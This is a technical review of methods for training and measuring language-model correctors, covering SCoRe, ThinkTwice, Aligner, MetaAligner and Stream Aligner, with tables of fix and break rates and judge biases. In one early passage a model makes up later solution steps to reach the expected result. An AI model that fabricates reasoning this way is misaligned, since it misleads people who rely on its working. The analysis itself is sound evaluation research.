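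Their explanation is that models can't reliably judge their own reasoning, and later evidence mostly supports it. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, examined correct answers that models had made wrong on review. In 69.6% of these cases, the model had seen an error that wasn't there, while new calculation mistakes accounted for only 6.9%. Models that can solve a problem also can't always repair someone else's attempt at it. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the first wrong step of a student's solution in place, even when it could solve that step on its own. It sometimes made up later steps to reach the expected result.

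The broad claim that unaided revision lowers accuracy no longer holds. Yang and colleagues found that it raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics by about seven points. In *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), revision raised the small open model Qwen3-4B from 56.0% to 64.1% over five harder mathematics benchmarks, before the model had been trained to revise. These scores are pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is right, so they can hide damage to the other three. *ThinkTwice* also reports that a leading model lost slightly on competition problems when prompted to reconsider. The earlier paper's objections to using known answers and unequal budgets have held up better than the claim in its title, and they apply to trained correctors too.

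### Why recorded corrections taught so little

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise its own answers. They first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition-level mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and then revise its answers. One method, STaR, kept only the records in which a revision turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with separately generated right ones, much as Self-Corrector does, but trained a single model to answer and to revise. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. Their own method, SCoRe, replaced recorded corrections with reinforcement learning.

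They report repairs and damage as percentages of all problems. On the 500 test problems these convert to the following counts and rates:

| Model | Right at first | Right after revision | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 13 | 11 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
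| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The paper's text reports that damage fell from 15.8% to 1.4% of correct answers, but those figures are shares of all problems. As a share of correct first answers, damage fell from 30.0% to 2.3%.

One difficulty with fine-tuning on recorded corrections is that the records contain mistakes the model made before training, and training changes the mistakes it makes. Kumar and colleagues tested the Pair-SFT model as training progressed and found that it got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

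The model also learned to change almost nothing. Most of a good revision repeats the first answer, so a model can achieve a low loss by copying. Measurements showed that the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Adding right–right examples led the models to break fewer right answers, but STaR's fix rate fell by more than half and Pair-SFT stopped repairing anything. A low break rate can therefore mean either that a corrector has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones or that it has stopped correcting.

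### Two stages of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning handles the model's changing mistakes by training it on answers it has just written, but this alone does not stop the model from learning not to revise. On training problems it has already learned to solve, correcting a poor first answer receives the same full reward as getting the first answer right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the difference between them did not grow.

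SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer and pays a heavy penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can't improve its score by getting better at the first attempt, so it has to learn to make useful changes at the second. The next stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to a constant α times the change in correctness. With α = 2, for example, the second answer would earn these rewards:

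| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

Spoiling a right answer is now worse than failing to fix a wrong one. An ordinary correctness reward gives both a zero.

In mathematics, most of SCoRe's advantage over the original model came from preserving correct answers. It broke 72 fewer answers than the original model and fixed six more. In code, most of the advantage came from fixing more errors. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the original Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed 13 programs and broke eight, while the trained version fixed 25 and broke five. The trained version's fix rate was about 32% and its break rate about 6%. These counts are small, particularly for broken programs, so a few programs either way would change the rates noticeably.

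Both stages of SCoRe helped. Without the first stage, the gain from revision in mathematics fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. SCoRe also passed the kind of test Huang and colleagues had called for. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 solutions for first answers and 16 for revisions raised it by 10.5.

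An external corrector partly avoids the mismatch between the drafts it trains on and those it later corrects, because the upstream model's weights stay fixed and its drafts don't change during training. The mismatch returns when a developer puts the corrector behind another model. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, models repaired a fixed set of wrong programs written by PaLM 2. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% and SCoRe 60.6%, compared with 47.3% for the untrained model. When Pair-SFT revised its own programs on HumanEval, it fixed about seven and broke ten. Training on supervised pairs may therefore be enough to teach a model to repair another model's mistakes. But the PaLM 2 set contained no correct programs, so the test doesn't show whether Pair-SFT would have left correct programs unchanged.

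### Training and measurement since 2025

SCoRe's training method does not transfer easily to very small models. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that its first stage collapsed with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the reward fell to zero. When this model's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two answers are so similar, a penalty for changing the first also limits changes to the second. Training no longer collapsed when they fine-tuned the model beforehand to give two different answers.

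Before any such training, the same model shows how differently prompts can balance the two rates. These figures again convert shares of all problems into shares of wrong and right drafts:

| Way of prompting Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request to correct | 2.5% | 1.4% | +0.8 points |
| Model criticises its own program | 5.0% | 19.2% | −5.6 points |
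| GPT-4.1 criticises the program | 12.5% | 20.5% | −2.0 points |

Advice from a much stronger critic more than doubled the fix rate compared with self-criticism but did not reduce the damage to correct answers. Cho and colleagues' own method, CoCoS, drops the first-stage penalty and gives partial credit for the share of tests a program passes. Its total reward is half the first program's score plus the change from the first to the second. A fully repaired program earns 1, one that was correct both times earns 0.5, and a spoiled one earns −0.5. Because a repair earns more than being correct both times, this reward could train a model to give worse first answers, but Cho and colleagues report that CoCoS improved first answers as well.

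Jiao and colleagues use a simpler reward in ThinkTwice, which trains a model to solve a problem and then revise one of its own solutions, giving credit only for a correct final answer in each case. ThinkTwice picks the solution to revise at random, so the model practises on right and wrong drafts in the proportion it currently produces them. Early in training it mainly learns to repair drafts, and later, as its first answers improve, it mainly learns to preserve them. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 65.6% before revision and 71.9% after, compared with 62.2% and 67.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning without the revision phase.

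Of these recent systems, ThinkTwice also comes closest to an external corrector. Jiao and colleagues had each trained model revise solutions written by the others, and the ThinkTwice model got the best average whichever model had written the draft. This result isn't enough to conclude that the plain reward, which gave Kumar and colleagues difficulties, works after all, because the models and training schedules differ and the pass@4 scores don't separate repairs from damage.

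Other recent measures omit damage to correct answers. *ScRPO* (2025) measures self-correction by accuracy on previously wrong answers, which gives a fix rate but no break rate. Counting how often a model corrects itself is also a poor measure. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), two of the trained models corrected themselves less often than before but became more accurate.

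A developer can also limit damage by checking each revision before accepting it. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) runs diagnostic checks and keeps the original answer unless the replacement passes them. The method accepted 17 successful repairs on GSM8K and replaced two correct answers with wrong ones across two other arithmetic sets. But the checks also rejected 38 correct replacements on a further set.

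Damage also depends on how much the reviser knows compared with whoever wrote the draft. In Reitich's experiments, two untrained models read each other's worked solutions. After reading solutions from the stronger Llama 3.2, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones. Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solutions, fixed 32 of 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of 419 right ones. The second result is discouraging for a small corrector behind a much stronger model, because there too a strong solver receives a weaker model's solution. A trained corrector could, however, learn to resist bad suggestions in a way that these models had not.

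Access to the original evidence can also reduce damage. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compared correcting speech transcripts using only the text with correcting them using both the text and the recording. On three collections of speech, the text-only corrector broke 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of transcripts that had no errors. With the audio, the rates were 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3%. In one case the text-only version changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which is just as plausible without the audio. When the model corrected its own transcripts, it also repaired slightly fewer errors with the audio, so part of the improvement came from making fewer changes. When it corrected another system's transcripts, it repaired more errors and did less damage with the audio, although differences between the prompts may explain some of the extra repairs.

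## Experiments scored by preference judges

Most of what people ask chatbots has no single correct answer. It is a matter of judgement whether advice to an angry parent is helpful or a refusal is too curt. Most of Aligner's results are therefore preference judgements made by GPT-4.

### Training Aligner

Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions from public sources such as ShareGPT, where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families wrote the drafts. Filtering left about 57,000 question-draft pairs, according to the project website. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the drafts, following principles of helpfulness and 14 principles of harmlessness and keeping any content that already met them. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, the largest share. The largest training set had 50,000 triples of question,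 draft and correction.

Before this training, the corrector could go through a warm-up in which it learned to copy the draft, so that it would then only have to learn where to make changes. The idea comes from residual networks, image-recognition models whose layers pass their input along unchanged and learn only what to add to it.

Ji and colleagues tried warm-up sets equal to 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the 50,000 examples. The 20% set, 10,000 examples of pure copying, worked best, and correctors with a warm-up usually beat those without one. The benefit seems to have been modest, though. In an early version of the paper, they write that the right proportion is hard to find and that they usually skipped the step. The ablation ranks correctors by overall performance, so it can't show whether the warm-up helped by preserving good drafts or in some other way.

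### Wins and losses behind eleven models

The upstream models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and eight open models, all from 2023. Each answered about 700 questions from BeaverTails and 700 from HarmfulQA, two collections built largely from questions that invite harmful answers. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

With Aligner-7B, the 7-billion-parameter corrector, the net preference rate averaged +21.9% for helpfulness and +23.8% for harmlessness. Claude 2, at +63.9%, raises the helpfulness average substantially; without it, the average is just under 18%.

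The early version of the paper also lists wins, ties and losses. These are the helpfulness verdicts for seven of the models, with the two question sets added together:

| Upstream model | Correction preferred | Tie | Draft preferred | Net preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1,120 | 50 | 227 | +63.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 783 | 246 | 367 | +29.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 717 | 210 | 469 | +17.8% |
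| GPT-4 | 627 | 387 | 383 | +17.5% |
| Beaver-v1 | 362 | 890 | 147 | +15.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 255 | 1,014 | 131 | +8.9% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 560 | 268 | 570 | −0.7% |

GPT-4 and Beaver-v1, a small model with safety training, have similar net rates, but the judge preferred the original answer in 27% of GPT-4's comparisons and 11% of Beaver-v1's. According to this judge, a company that used Aligner-7B to correct GPT-4's answers would have improved more answers than it worsened, but it would have made more than one in four less helpful.

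Corrected answers lost far fewer comparisons on harmlessness. For GPT-4, the corrected answer won 407 comparisons, tied 961 and lost 31. Ji and colleagues suggest that safety is easier to assess and improve, since a plain refusal is often enough.

All of Aligner-7B's net losses were in helpfulness on HarmfulQA: 1.0 points for Vicuna-33B, 5.7 for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6 for Llama2-70B-Chat. For Llama2-70B-Chat, Ji and colleagues point out that its drafts were already good and that it had written some of the training corrections itself, so a corrector trained on them could improve its answers very little. But GPT-4 wrote many more of the corrections, and its own answers still gained. They attribute that gain mainly to GPT-4's short refusals of sensitive questions, often only a sentence or two, to which the corrector could add an explanation or a safer alternative. If so, the gain depends on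 how one model from 2023 handled refusals, and there is little reason to expect the same gain for a model that already explains its refusals.

Larger correctors did better on the hardest case, Llama2-70B-Chat, whose average helpfulness went from −0.7% with the 7-billion-parameter corrector to +8.5% with 13 billion parameters and +20.1% with 70 billion. Elsewhere the pattern is irregular. Across the same three corrector sizes, GPT-4's figures were +17.5%, +29.5% and +21.7%, and Alpaca-7B's were +36.5%, +6.0% and +39.1%.

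The amount of training data had an odder effect. When correcting Vicuna-13B's answers, an Aligner-7B trained on 20,000 triples won 758 helpfulness comparisons, tied 275 and lost 366. With 30,000 triples, it won only 253, tied 1,024 and lost 122. With 50,000, it won 783 and lost 367. Several other upstream models also had far more ties with the 30,000-triple corrector. The most likely explanation is that this version copied the original answer much more often, although the counts alone can't prove it. If so, two correctors trained by the same recipe can differ greatly in how much they leave unchanged, and a developer can't infer this from the recipe.

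Gains were much smaller in mathematics, where answers can be checked. GPT-4 improved by between 0.11% and 0.12%. This fits the earlier doubt about small correctors, since adding a considerate explanation to a refusal takes much less knowledge than finding an error in a strong model's calculation.

### Where the 68.9% comes from

The abstract of the paper's current version reports that Aligner-7B improves helpfulness by an average of 68.9%. That number is the mean of two columns in the results, 82.5% for empathy in emotional conversations and 55.2% for dialogue summaries. On the two safety question sets, the average helpfulness improvement is still 21.9%. Because the newer figure measures performance on different tasks, comparing abstracts across versions could easily give the false impression that the corrector had become three times as good.

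Averages across such different tasks are also a poor measure of a corrector's general ability, because the score on a task depends heavily on whether the corrector was trained for it. In an experiment on empathy in the early version, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the trained Aligner-7B on 4,300 further examples, in which GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had made replies to emotional messages more empathetic. Before this fine-tuning, Aligner-7B slightly worsened GPT-4's replies, with a net rate of −10.1% for empathy, and afterwards it improved them, with a rate of +51.3%.

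The reported average loss in helpfulness from empathy training was less than 1%, but the results varied widely between models. Empathy training raised the 13-billion-parameter corrector's net rate for helpfulness by 28.9 points when correcting answers from Alpaca-7B, a weak, terse model, and lowered it by 16.1 points when correcting those from Llama2-70B-Chat, a strong one.

### GPT-4 as author and judge

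GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections Aligner was trained on and also judged the results. A language model may favour text that resembles its own, and Aligner's output should resemble GPT-4's revisions. With an upstream model like Alpaca-7B, whose drafts have a different style, any such bias would favour the corrected answer.

When GPT-4 is the upstream model, the direction of the bias is less clear because GPT-4 also wrote the draft. A second problem applies to every upstream model. The principles that guided the revisions roughly match the judge's criteria, so a corrector could score well by learning GPT-4's criteria for a good answer, whether or not users share them.

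Ji and colleagues removed duplicates between the training and test questions, which rules out the simplest kind of leakage but does not address shared preferences. They also had annotators review GPT-4's decision after it had compared two answers and given its reasons, and inspectors spot-checked the annotators. This should catch absurd verdicts, but it is weaker than an independent comparison because someone who has just read a fluent argument for one answer may be inclined to agree with it.

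A separate human comparison comes closer to meeting the objection. It tests Aligner-2B, the smallest corrector, on the outputs of four upstream models. However, it doesn't show how human judges would rate Aligner-7B, which produced the headline results, or the models left out of the comparison.

Length is another possible source of bias, since judges often mistake a longer answer for a better one. Ji and colleagues report answer lengths before and after correction by Aligner, which doesn't always add text. By their measure, Claude 2's answers grew from 26 to 90, while Llama2-70B-Chat's became shorter. Claude 2 also had the largest gain in helpfulness, and Llama2-70B-Chat had the only average loss. Two models can't establish a trend, and tripling the length of a bare refusal may well improve it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if length explained part of the preference.

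The best evidence that length isn't the whole explanation comes from AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard on which a model judge compares answers to general instructions with reference answers. Its main score adjusts statistically for length. A user of the system reported that adding Aligner-2B to GPT-4 Turbo raised this score from 55.0% to 58.3%, so the corrector seems to do more than add words. The gain is modest, and it's a single result from outside the paper's own experiments.

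### Repair or replacement?

When a judge prefers the corrected answer, the corrector may have removed a flaw, or it may have replaced a tolerable answer with one the judge liked better. The paper's examples include both cases.

In one example, a parent has caught their daughter watching videos on her tablet after she was told not to use YouTube. The draft recommends confiscating the tablet as punishment. Aligner-7B instead acknowledges the parent's anger, advises against taking the tablet away, and suggests an honest conversation and a system for the daughter to earn back her privileges.

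The draft is curt for a reply to an upset parent, and a sentence of sympathy would have fixed that. The corrector also reversed the advice. Many parents would consider a temporary ban reasonable, and nothing in the question shows that it would be wrong here. The new advice isn't fully consistent either, since the daughter can only earn back privileges she has lost. A judge asked about empathy would rightly prefer the correction. But the change to the advice looks like over-correction by the definition used so far, and a single preference verdict doesn't distinguish it from the improvement in tone.

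Another user had built a shelf from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated the user and offered to help with any concerns about stability. Aligner-13B kept most of this good draft but made the rest worse. It copied the congratulations word for word and reworded the offer of help, but it added, without any basis, that the shelf would surely be sturdy. It ended with a long, rambling sentence about wanting to help people achieve their goals.

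In a clearer repair, Alpaca-7B was asked how to traumatise someone physically without being arrested, and it listed ways of hurting people. The corrector replaced the list with a refusal and a suggestion to talk to the person. Almost everyone would agree that the draft was unacceptable. Such agreement probably explains why the corrector lost so few harmlessness comparisons, while helpfulness verdicts were mixed.

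The published wins and losses combine drafts that needed repair with drafts that didn't. To measure fix and break rates in these experiments, researchers would have to separate the two groups before correction.

### Prompted revision and ordinary fine-tuning

Developers can also ask the upstream model to improve its own answer. Ji and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, self-critique, GPT-4 criticised its answer and then rewrote it. In the current version of the paper, this raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for Aligner-7B. The earlier version used the larger Aligner-13B, which slightly outperformed self-critique on both question sets (+33.9% against +31.7%, and +25.1% against +22.6%).

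The trained corrector, Aligner-7B, did better on harmlessness, with net rates for GPT-4 of +25.8% and +28.0%, compared with +19.9% and +18.4% for self-critique in the early version. Running a small corrector once also costs less than running GPT-4 two more times. But a developer who mainly wanted more helpful answers would have done better with the self-critique prompt than with Aligner-7B.

The simpler method used a revision prompt from Constitutional AI, an approach developed at Anthropic in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. Ji and colleagues ran it on all eleven models. These are the average helpfulness results for six of them:

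| Upstream model | Aligner-7B | Prompted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat | −0.7% | +48.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | +25.0% | +34.4% |
| GPT-4 | +17.5% | +20.1% |
| Claude 2 | +63.9% | −1.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | +19.2% | −20.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.5% | −20.0% |

The prompt beat the corrector on helpfulness for three models, GPT-4 and the two largest open ones, but it made the weakest models much less helpful. Ji and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that a model must be able to follow instructions before it can revise on request. Claude 2 doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because it repeated its brief refusals when prompted. On harmlessness, Aligner-7B beat the prompt for all eleven models except the three Llama 2 chat models.

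Models have become much better at following instructions since 2023, so these results suggest that prompting would now be a stronger alternative. The two methods can also be combined. When Aligner corrected answers that Llama2-70B-Chat had already revised, the judge preferred the corrected answers to the revised ones by a net 28.5% for helpfulness. This is surprising because Aligner-7B brought no gain when it corrected the same model's first drafts. The prompt may have produced text that the corrector or the judge handled differently.

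If developers control the upstream model's weights, a second alternative is to skip the corrector and fine-tune that model on the same corrected answers. Ji and colleagues tried this with Alpaca-7B. Compared with the fine-tuned model, Aligner's corrections of the original model's answers had a net advantage in helpfulness of 2.4% on BeaverTails and 23.1% on HarmfulQA. The difference in harmlessness was below half a point on both, so reading the draft seems to have added almost nothing to safety beyond the effect of training on the corrected answers.

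### A direction for copying or correcting

Ji and colleagues also looked for where the corrector determines how much to change. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the corrector's activations when it was copying with those when it was rewriting, and extracted a direction that separates the two cases. Activations further along this direction are associated with more correction.

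Ji and colleagues first used the direction to examine the model, comparing one example in which the corrector rewrote the draft with another in which it mostly copied it. During the first 20 tokens of output, the two cases differed mainly in the early layers. They conclude that, early in its processing, the corrector determines how heavily to edit. The two examples illustrate this idea but are too few to establish it.

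Then, as the corrector wrote, they added multiples of the direction to its activations or subtracted them. They compared each output with its draft by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The average edit distance changed almost in proportion to the multiple they added. A straight line fitted the averages with an R² of about 0.93, meaning it accounted for about 93% of the variation between settings.

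This is good evidence that the direction influences how much the corrector rewrites. Comparing activations alone could have found a by-product of rewriting, but changing the activations changed the behaviour. The result also suggests that a developer might turn editing down for a strong upstream model and up for a weak one without retraining.

Edit distance isn't evidence that the corrector can recognise flaws, because it counts a repaired error and a needless paraphrase in the same way. In the Moon answer, a stronger push towards correction might replace the false sentence about the Earth's shadow or reword the two true ones. The direction could equally represent "this draft is flawed" or "write something different".

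Researchers could distinguish these explanations by steering the corrector on a mixture of right and wrong drafts and measuring its fix and break rates. If the direction reflects error detection, steering towards correction should increase fixes much more than breaks. If it only controls the amount of rewriting, both should rise together, as they did when a prompt urged Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors. The R² can't distinguish the explanations because it describes how regular the average change in wording was, and a corrector could damage good drafts just as regularly.

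### Correcting towards stated objectives

Aligner always corrects towards the principles behind its training data. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a corrector that takes its objectives from the prompt, so a user can ask for a more harmless answer, a funnier one, or both.

The training data consist of pairs of existing answers, with a record of which is better on each objective. Suppose answer A is more helpful and answer B is more harmless. This pair gives two training examples. One has B as the draft and A as the target, with an instruction to make the answer more helpful. The other reverses these roles, with an instruction to make the answer more harmless. If A and B are equally truthful, a third example uses one as the draft and the other as the target, with an instruction to keep truthfulness the same. Because neither answer is always the target, the corrector has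 to use the stated objective.

The corrector starts with a copying warm-up like Aligner's, then trains on the equal pairs, and finally on the unequal ones. When Yang and colleagues left out the warm-up, the average win rate of the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 80.8% to 80.0% on one dataset and from 49.8% to 49.3% on another. This is a second sign that a copying warm-up makes little difference to preference scores. Leaving out the equal pairs lowered the win rate by about 3.5 points on each dataset.

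The second stage is an odd way to teach restraint, because its drafts meet the stated objectives as well as its targets do, yet the targets are different texts. The corrector therefore practises replacing acceptable content with other acceptable content, which is over-correction by definition. The extra examples may raise the win rate by teaching the corrector what the objectives mean, but they may also make it more likely to rewrite sound drafts, and a preference score can't detect that change.

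Yang and colleagues tested versions of their corrector with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the outputs of ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. The tests covered ten combinations of dataset and objective, including three for mental health analysis, for which experts had labelled 7,200 pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared each answer, before and after correction, with a reference answer from the dataset. The reported gain is the difference between the two win rates. This scale differs from Aligner's net preference rate, so the percentages shouldn't be compared directly.

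The only negative result among the 300 was a 3.8-point drop in Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness with the smallest corrector. The 7-billion-parameter version raised it by 19.2 points. Corrector size mattered more consistently than it had for Aligner. The average honesty gain was 11.5 points with the smallest corrector, 34.4 with the middle one and 43.8 with the largest. Within most upstream model families, larger models gained less.

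Yang and colleagues trained an Aligner on helpfulness alone and used it to correct outputs from Llama2-7B-Chat. Its win rate on helpfulness was 81.9%, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner's 82.0%, but it fell behind on harmlessness (72.0% against 77.5%) and humour (70.1% against 83.0%). Naming the objectives brought no benefit on helpfulness, which both correctors had trained for, but it helped on harmlessness and humour, which this Aligner had not trained for.

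MetaAligner also accepts objectives it was not trained on. When the 7-billion-parameter version corrected Llama2-70B-Chat's answers, adding "specific" to the prompt raised the win rate on that quality by 25.2 points, adding "readable" raised it by 17.5, and adding "factual" raised it by 14.5. An answer could have won on factuality just by sounding more factual, because the corrector had no source to check facts against and the judge had only the reference answer and its own knowledge. Adding "fair" lowered the scores for readability and factuality, so even a corrector with explicit instructions makes trade-offs that its user didn't request.

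In one of these tests, GPT-4 again both supplied the preferences in the UltraFeedback dataset and judged the results. For the dataset that includes humour, separate reward models supplied the training preferences, and most results also improved, so the gains don't depend entirely on GPT-4's agreement with its own preferences.

### Tests with newer models

Aligner and MetaAligner corrected models that are now two or three years old. Researchers have since built more correctors, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) compared several on six question sets. The most informative recent test with preference judges is in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026), which describes correctors built on the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite 3.3, a family of small open models that IBM released in 2025.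 Each corrector targets one kind of harm and is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed.

The test used three safety datasets: BeaverTails, HarmfulQA and SafeRLHF. Two open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, compared each potentially harmful answer with its correction. Neither judge belongs to the correctors' model family, which avoids the most obvious form of self-preference. The test also included a baseline missing from Aligner's main results, in which ordinary instruction-following models with no training as correctors corrected the answers.

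The trained correctors did well, but the untrained Granite models performed similarly. The paper suggests that a corrector focused on a single kind of harm may neglect other qualities, such as relevance to the question. Instruction-following models of 2025 may also have already learned most of what correction training used to teach. A developer may now get much the same result by prompting a small general model on questions like these, where a considerate refusal usually wins. The test doesn't show whether training still helps a corrector leave good answers unchanged, because the win rates are averages over answers chosen for their potential to be harmful.

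## Experiments that correct one sentence at a time

Stream Aligner corrects each sentence before the upstream model writes the next, whereas Aligner corrects the finished answer. Lou and colleagues tested Stream Aligner on conversation and mathematics, with upstream models from 2023 and 2024.

### The loop

The two models take turns. One correction round goes like this:

1. The upstream model reads the question and the prefix, which is empty at first, and writes one sentence.
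2. The corrector reads the question, the prefix and the new sentence, and either copies the sentence or rewrites it.
3. The corrector's version joins the prefix, and the upstream model's version drops out.
4. The upstream model continues from the longer prefix.

The loop ends when the corrector returns an empty sentence or the prefix reaches its maximum length. The prefix is then the answer.

In the Moon answer, the corrector would ideally copy the first two sentences and replace the third, which wrongly gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, with one about the Moon's sunlit half. The upstream model would then continue from the new sentence, even if it would otherwise have gone on to explain how the shadow moves.

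A worked example from Lou and colleagues shows the same effect in algebra. The task is to evaluate a³ + a⁴b² + a²b⁴ + b³, where a and b are the roots of x² − 4x + 5 = 0. The upstream model proposes using Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's roots to its coefficients, and the corrector copies that sentence unchanged. In its next sentence, the upstream model uses a and b for the coefficients as well as the roots and wrongly concludes that a + a = b. Without correction, it goes on to give a final answer of 10. The corrector renames the coefficients p and q, which gives a + b = p and ab = q. The upstream model then factors the expression properly and reaches the correct answer, 154.

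Like Aligner, the corrector works from text alone. But the upstream model has to continue a partly written answer, which some interfaces don't allow because they accept only a question.

### Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, keep the good

Each training example has four parts: a question, a prefix, the next sentence as the upstream model wrote it, and a corrected version of that sentence. The loss is the one Aligner uses, with the prefix added to what the corrector reads:

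−log μ(corrected sentence | original sentence, question, prefix)

For the conversation data, Lou and colleagues drew 40,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of helpful, harmless and deliberately provocative conversations, and kept 22,495 after removing duplicates. For mathematics, they took all 3,504 training questions from the three easiest of the five levels of MATH, the competition-style dataset that Kumar and colleagues also used. Five models, from Alpaca-7B to Llama3-70B-Instruct, wrote the draft sentences. Lou and colleagues then instructed GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which served as annotators, to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones.

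The rule's instruction to rewrite neutral sentences conflicts with preservation. Rewriting a neutral sentence is over-correction, even when the new version is better, and the corrector will learn the annotators' threshold for calling a sentence good enough to keep.

One published training example shows the problem. Someone has asked a question about sex, and the prefix already suggests educational resources or a talk with a healthcare professional. The draft's next sentence declines to give explicit content. The annotator replaced this slightly cold refusal with advice to explore resources on sexual health and talk to a trusted healthcare provider, which adds almost nothing to the prefix. In the algebra illustration, the corrector likewise took a correct step and added a sentence saying that the two halves of the expression could be handled separately.

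The rule is defensible in conversation, where few sentences are plainly wrong and a dull answer may need several small improvements. It is harder to defend in mathematics, where a correct step needs no improvement, although writing out the working may prevent a mistake later. The risk from needless edits also accumulates across sentences.

Lou and colleagues have released their training data as two files, one for conversation and one for mathematics. Counting the corrected sentences that are identical to their drafts would show how much of the corrector's training was copying. It may also be possible to adjust how much the corrector rewrites after training, because Stream Aligner, like Aligner, has a direction in its activations that increases or decreases rewriting.

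### A repair that the score would miss

Another training example asks for the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The prefix proposes converting the number to base 10 first. The draft then sets up the right sum and adds it up wrongly:

1 × 12³ + 5 × 12² + 3 × 12 + 1 = 2989

The corrected sentence writes out each term:

1728 + 720 + 36 + 1 = 2485

This is a good correction because it keeps the method, repairs the arithmetic and shows the working. But the error of 504 happens to be a multiple of 8, so 2989 (8 × 373 + 5) and 2485 (8 × 310 + 5) both leave a remainder of 5. If the upstream model divides correctly, it gets the right final answer from either number.

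For the mathematics tests, Lou and colleagues had GPT-4 compare only each response's final answer with the reference answer, ignoring the reasoning and giving no partial credit. Under that rule, the flawed draft and the repaired one would both count as correct. A corrector could also introduce an error into the reasoning, such as changing 2485 to 2989, without lowering its score.

Such coincidences are unusual, though a random error in this problem would have about a one in eight chance of leaving the remainder unchanged. More generally, each final answer depends on many choices to copy or rewrite a sentence. We can tell from final accuracy whether the whole loop helped, but not how often the corrector repaired a wrong sentence or spoiled a right one.

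### Helpfulness and harmlessness by round

The conversation test put a corrector with 2 billion parameters behind Llama2-70B-Chat. GPT-4 compared the corrected answers with the model's ordinary ones, and Lou and colleagues report net preference rates after different numbers of rounds:

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +46.9% | −30.6% |
| 1 | +63.2% | −29.2% |
| 2 | +70.9% | −32.7% |
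| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 4 | +73.4% | −23.1% |
| 5 | +62.7% | −13.0% |
| 6 | +51.0% | −12.0% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 8 | +27.9% | +20.0% |
| 9 | +17.5% | +25.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |

Stream Aligner's helpfulness peaks in round 3 and then falls steadily. Its harmlessness is negative in six of the first seven rows, meaning the judge rated the corrected answers more harmful than the originals. In the same test, Aligner scored +21.3% for helpfulness and +7.2% for harmlessness. Stream Aligner beats it on both measures only in rounds 3, 7 and 8.

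The best helpfulness and the best harmlessness come from different rounds. In the abstract on the conference website, Lou and colleagues nevertheless claim improvements of 76.1% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, which no single setting in the table achieved together. The abstracts of the preprint and the printed conference paper give 41.2% and 36.0%, which both come from round 7 and so describe a system that could be used. Lou and colleagues call this pair a "maximum improvement", although helpfulness was much higher in round 3.

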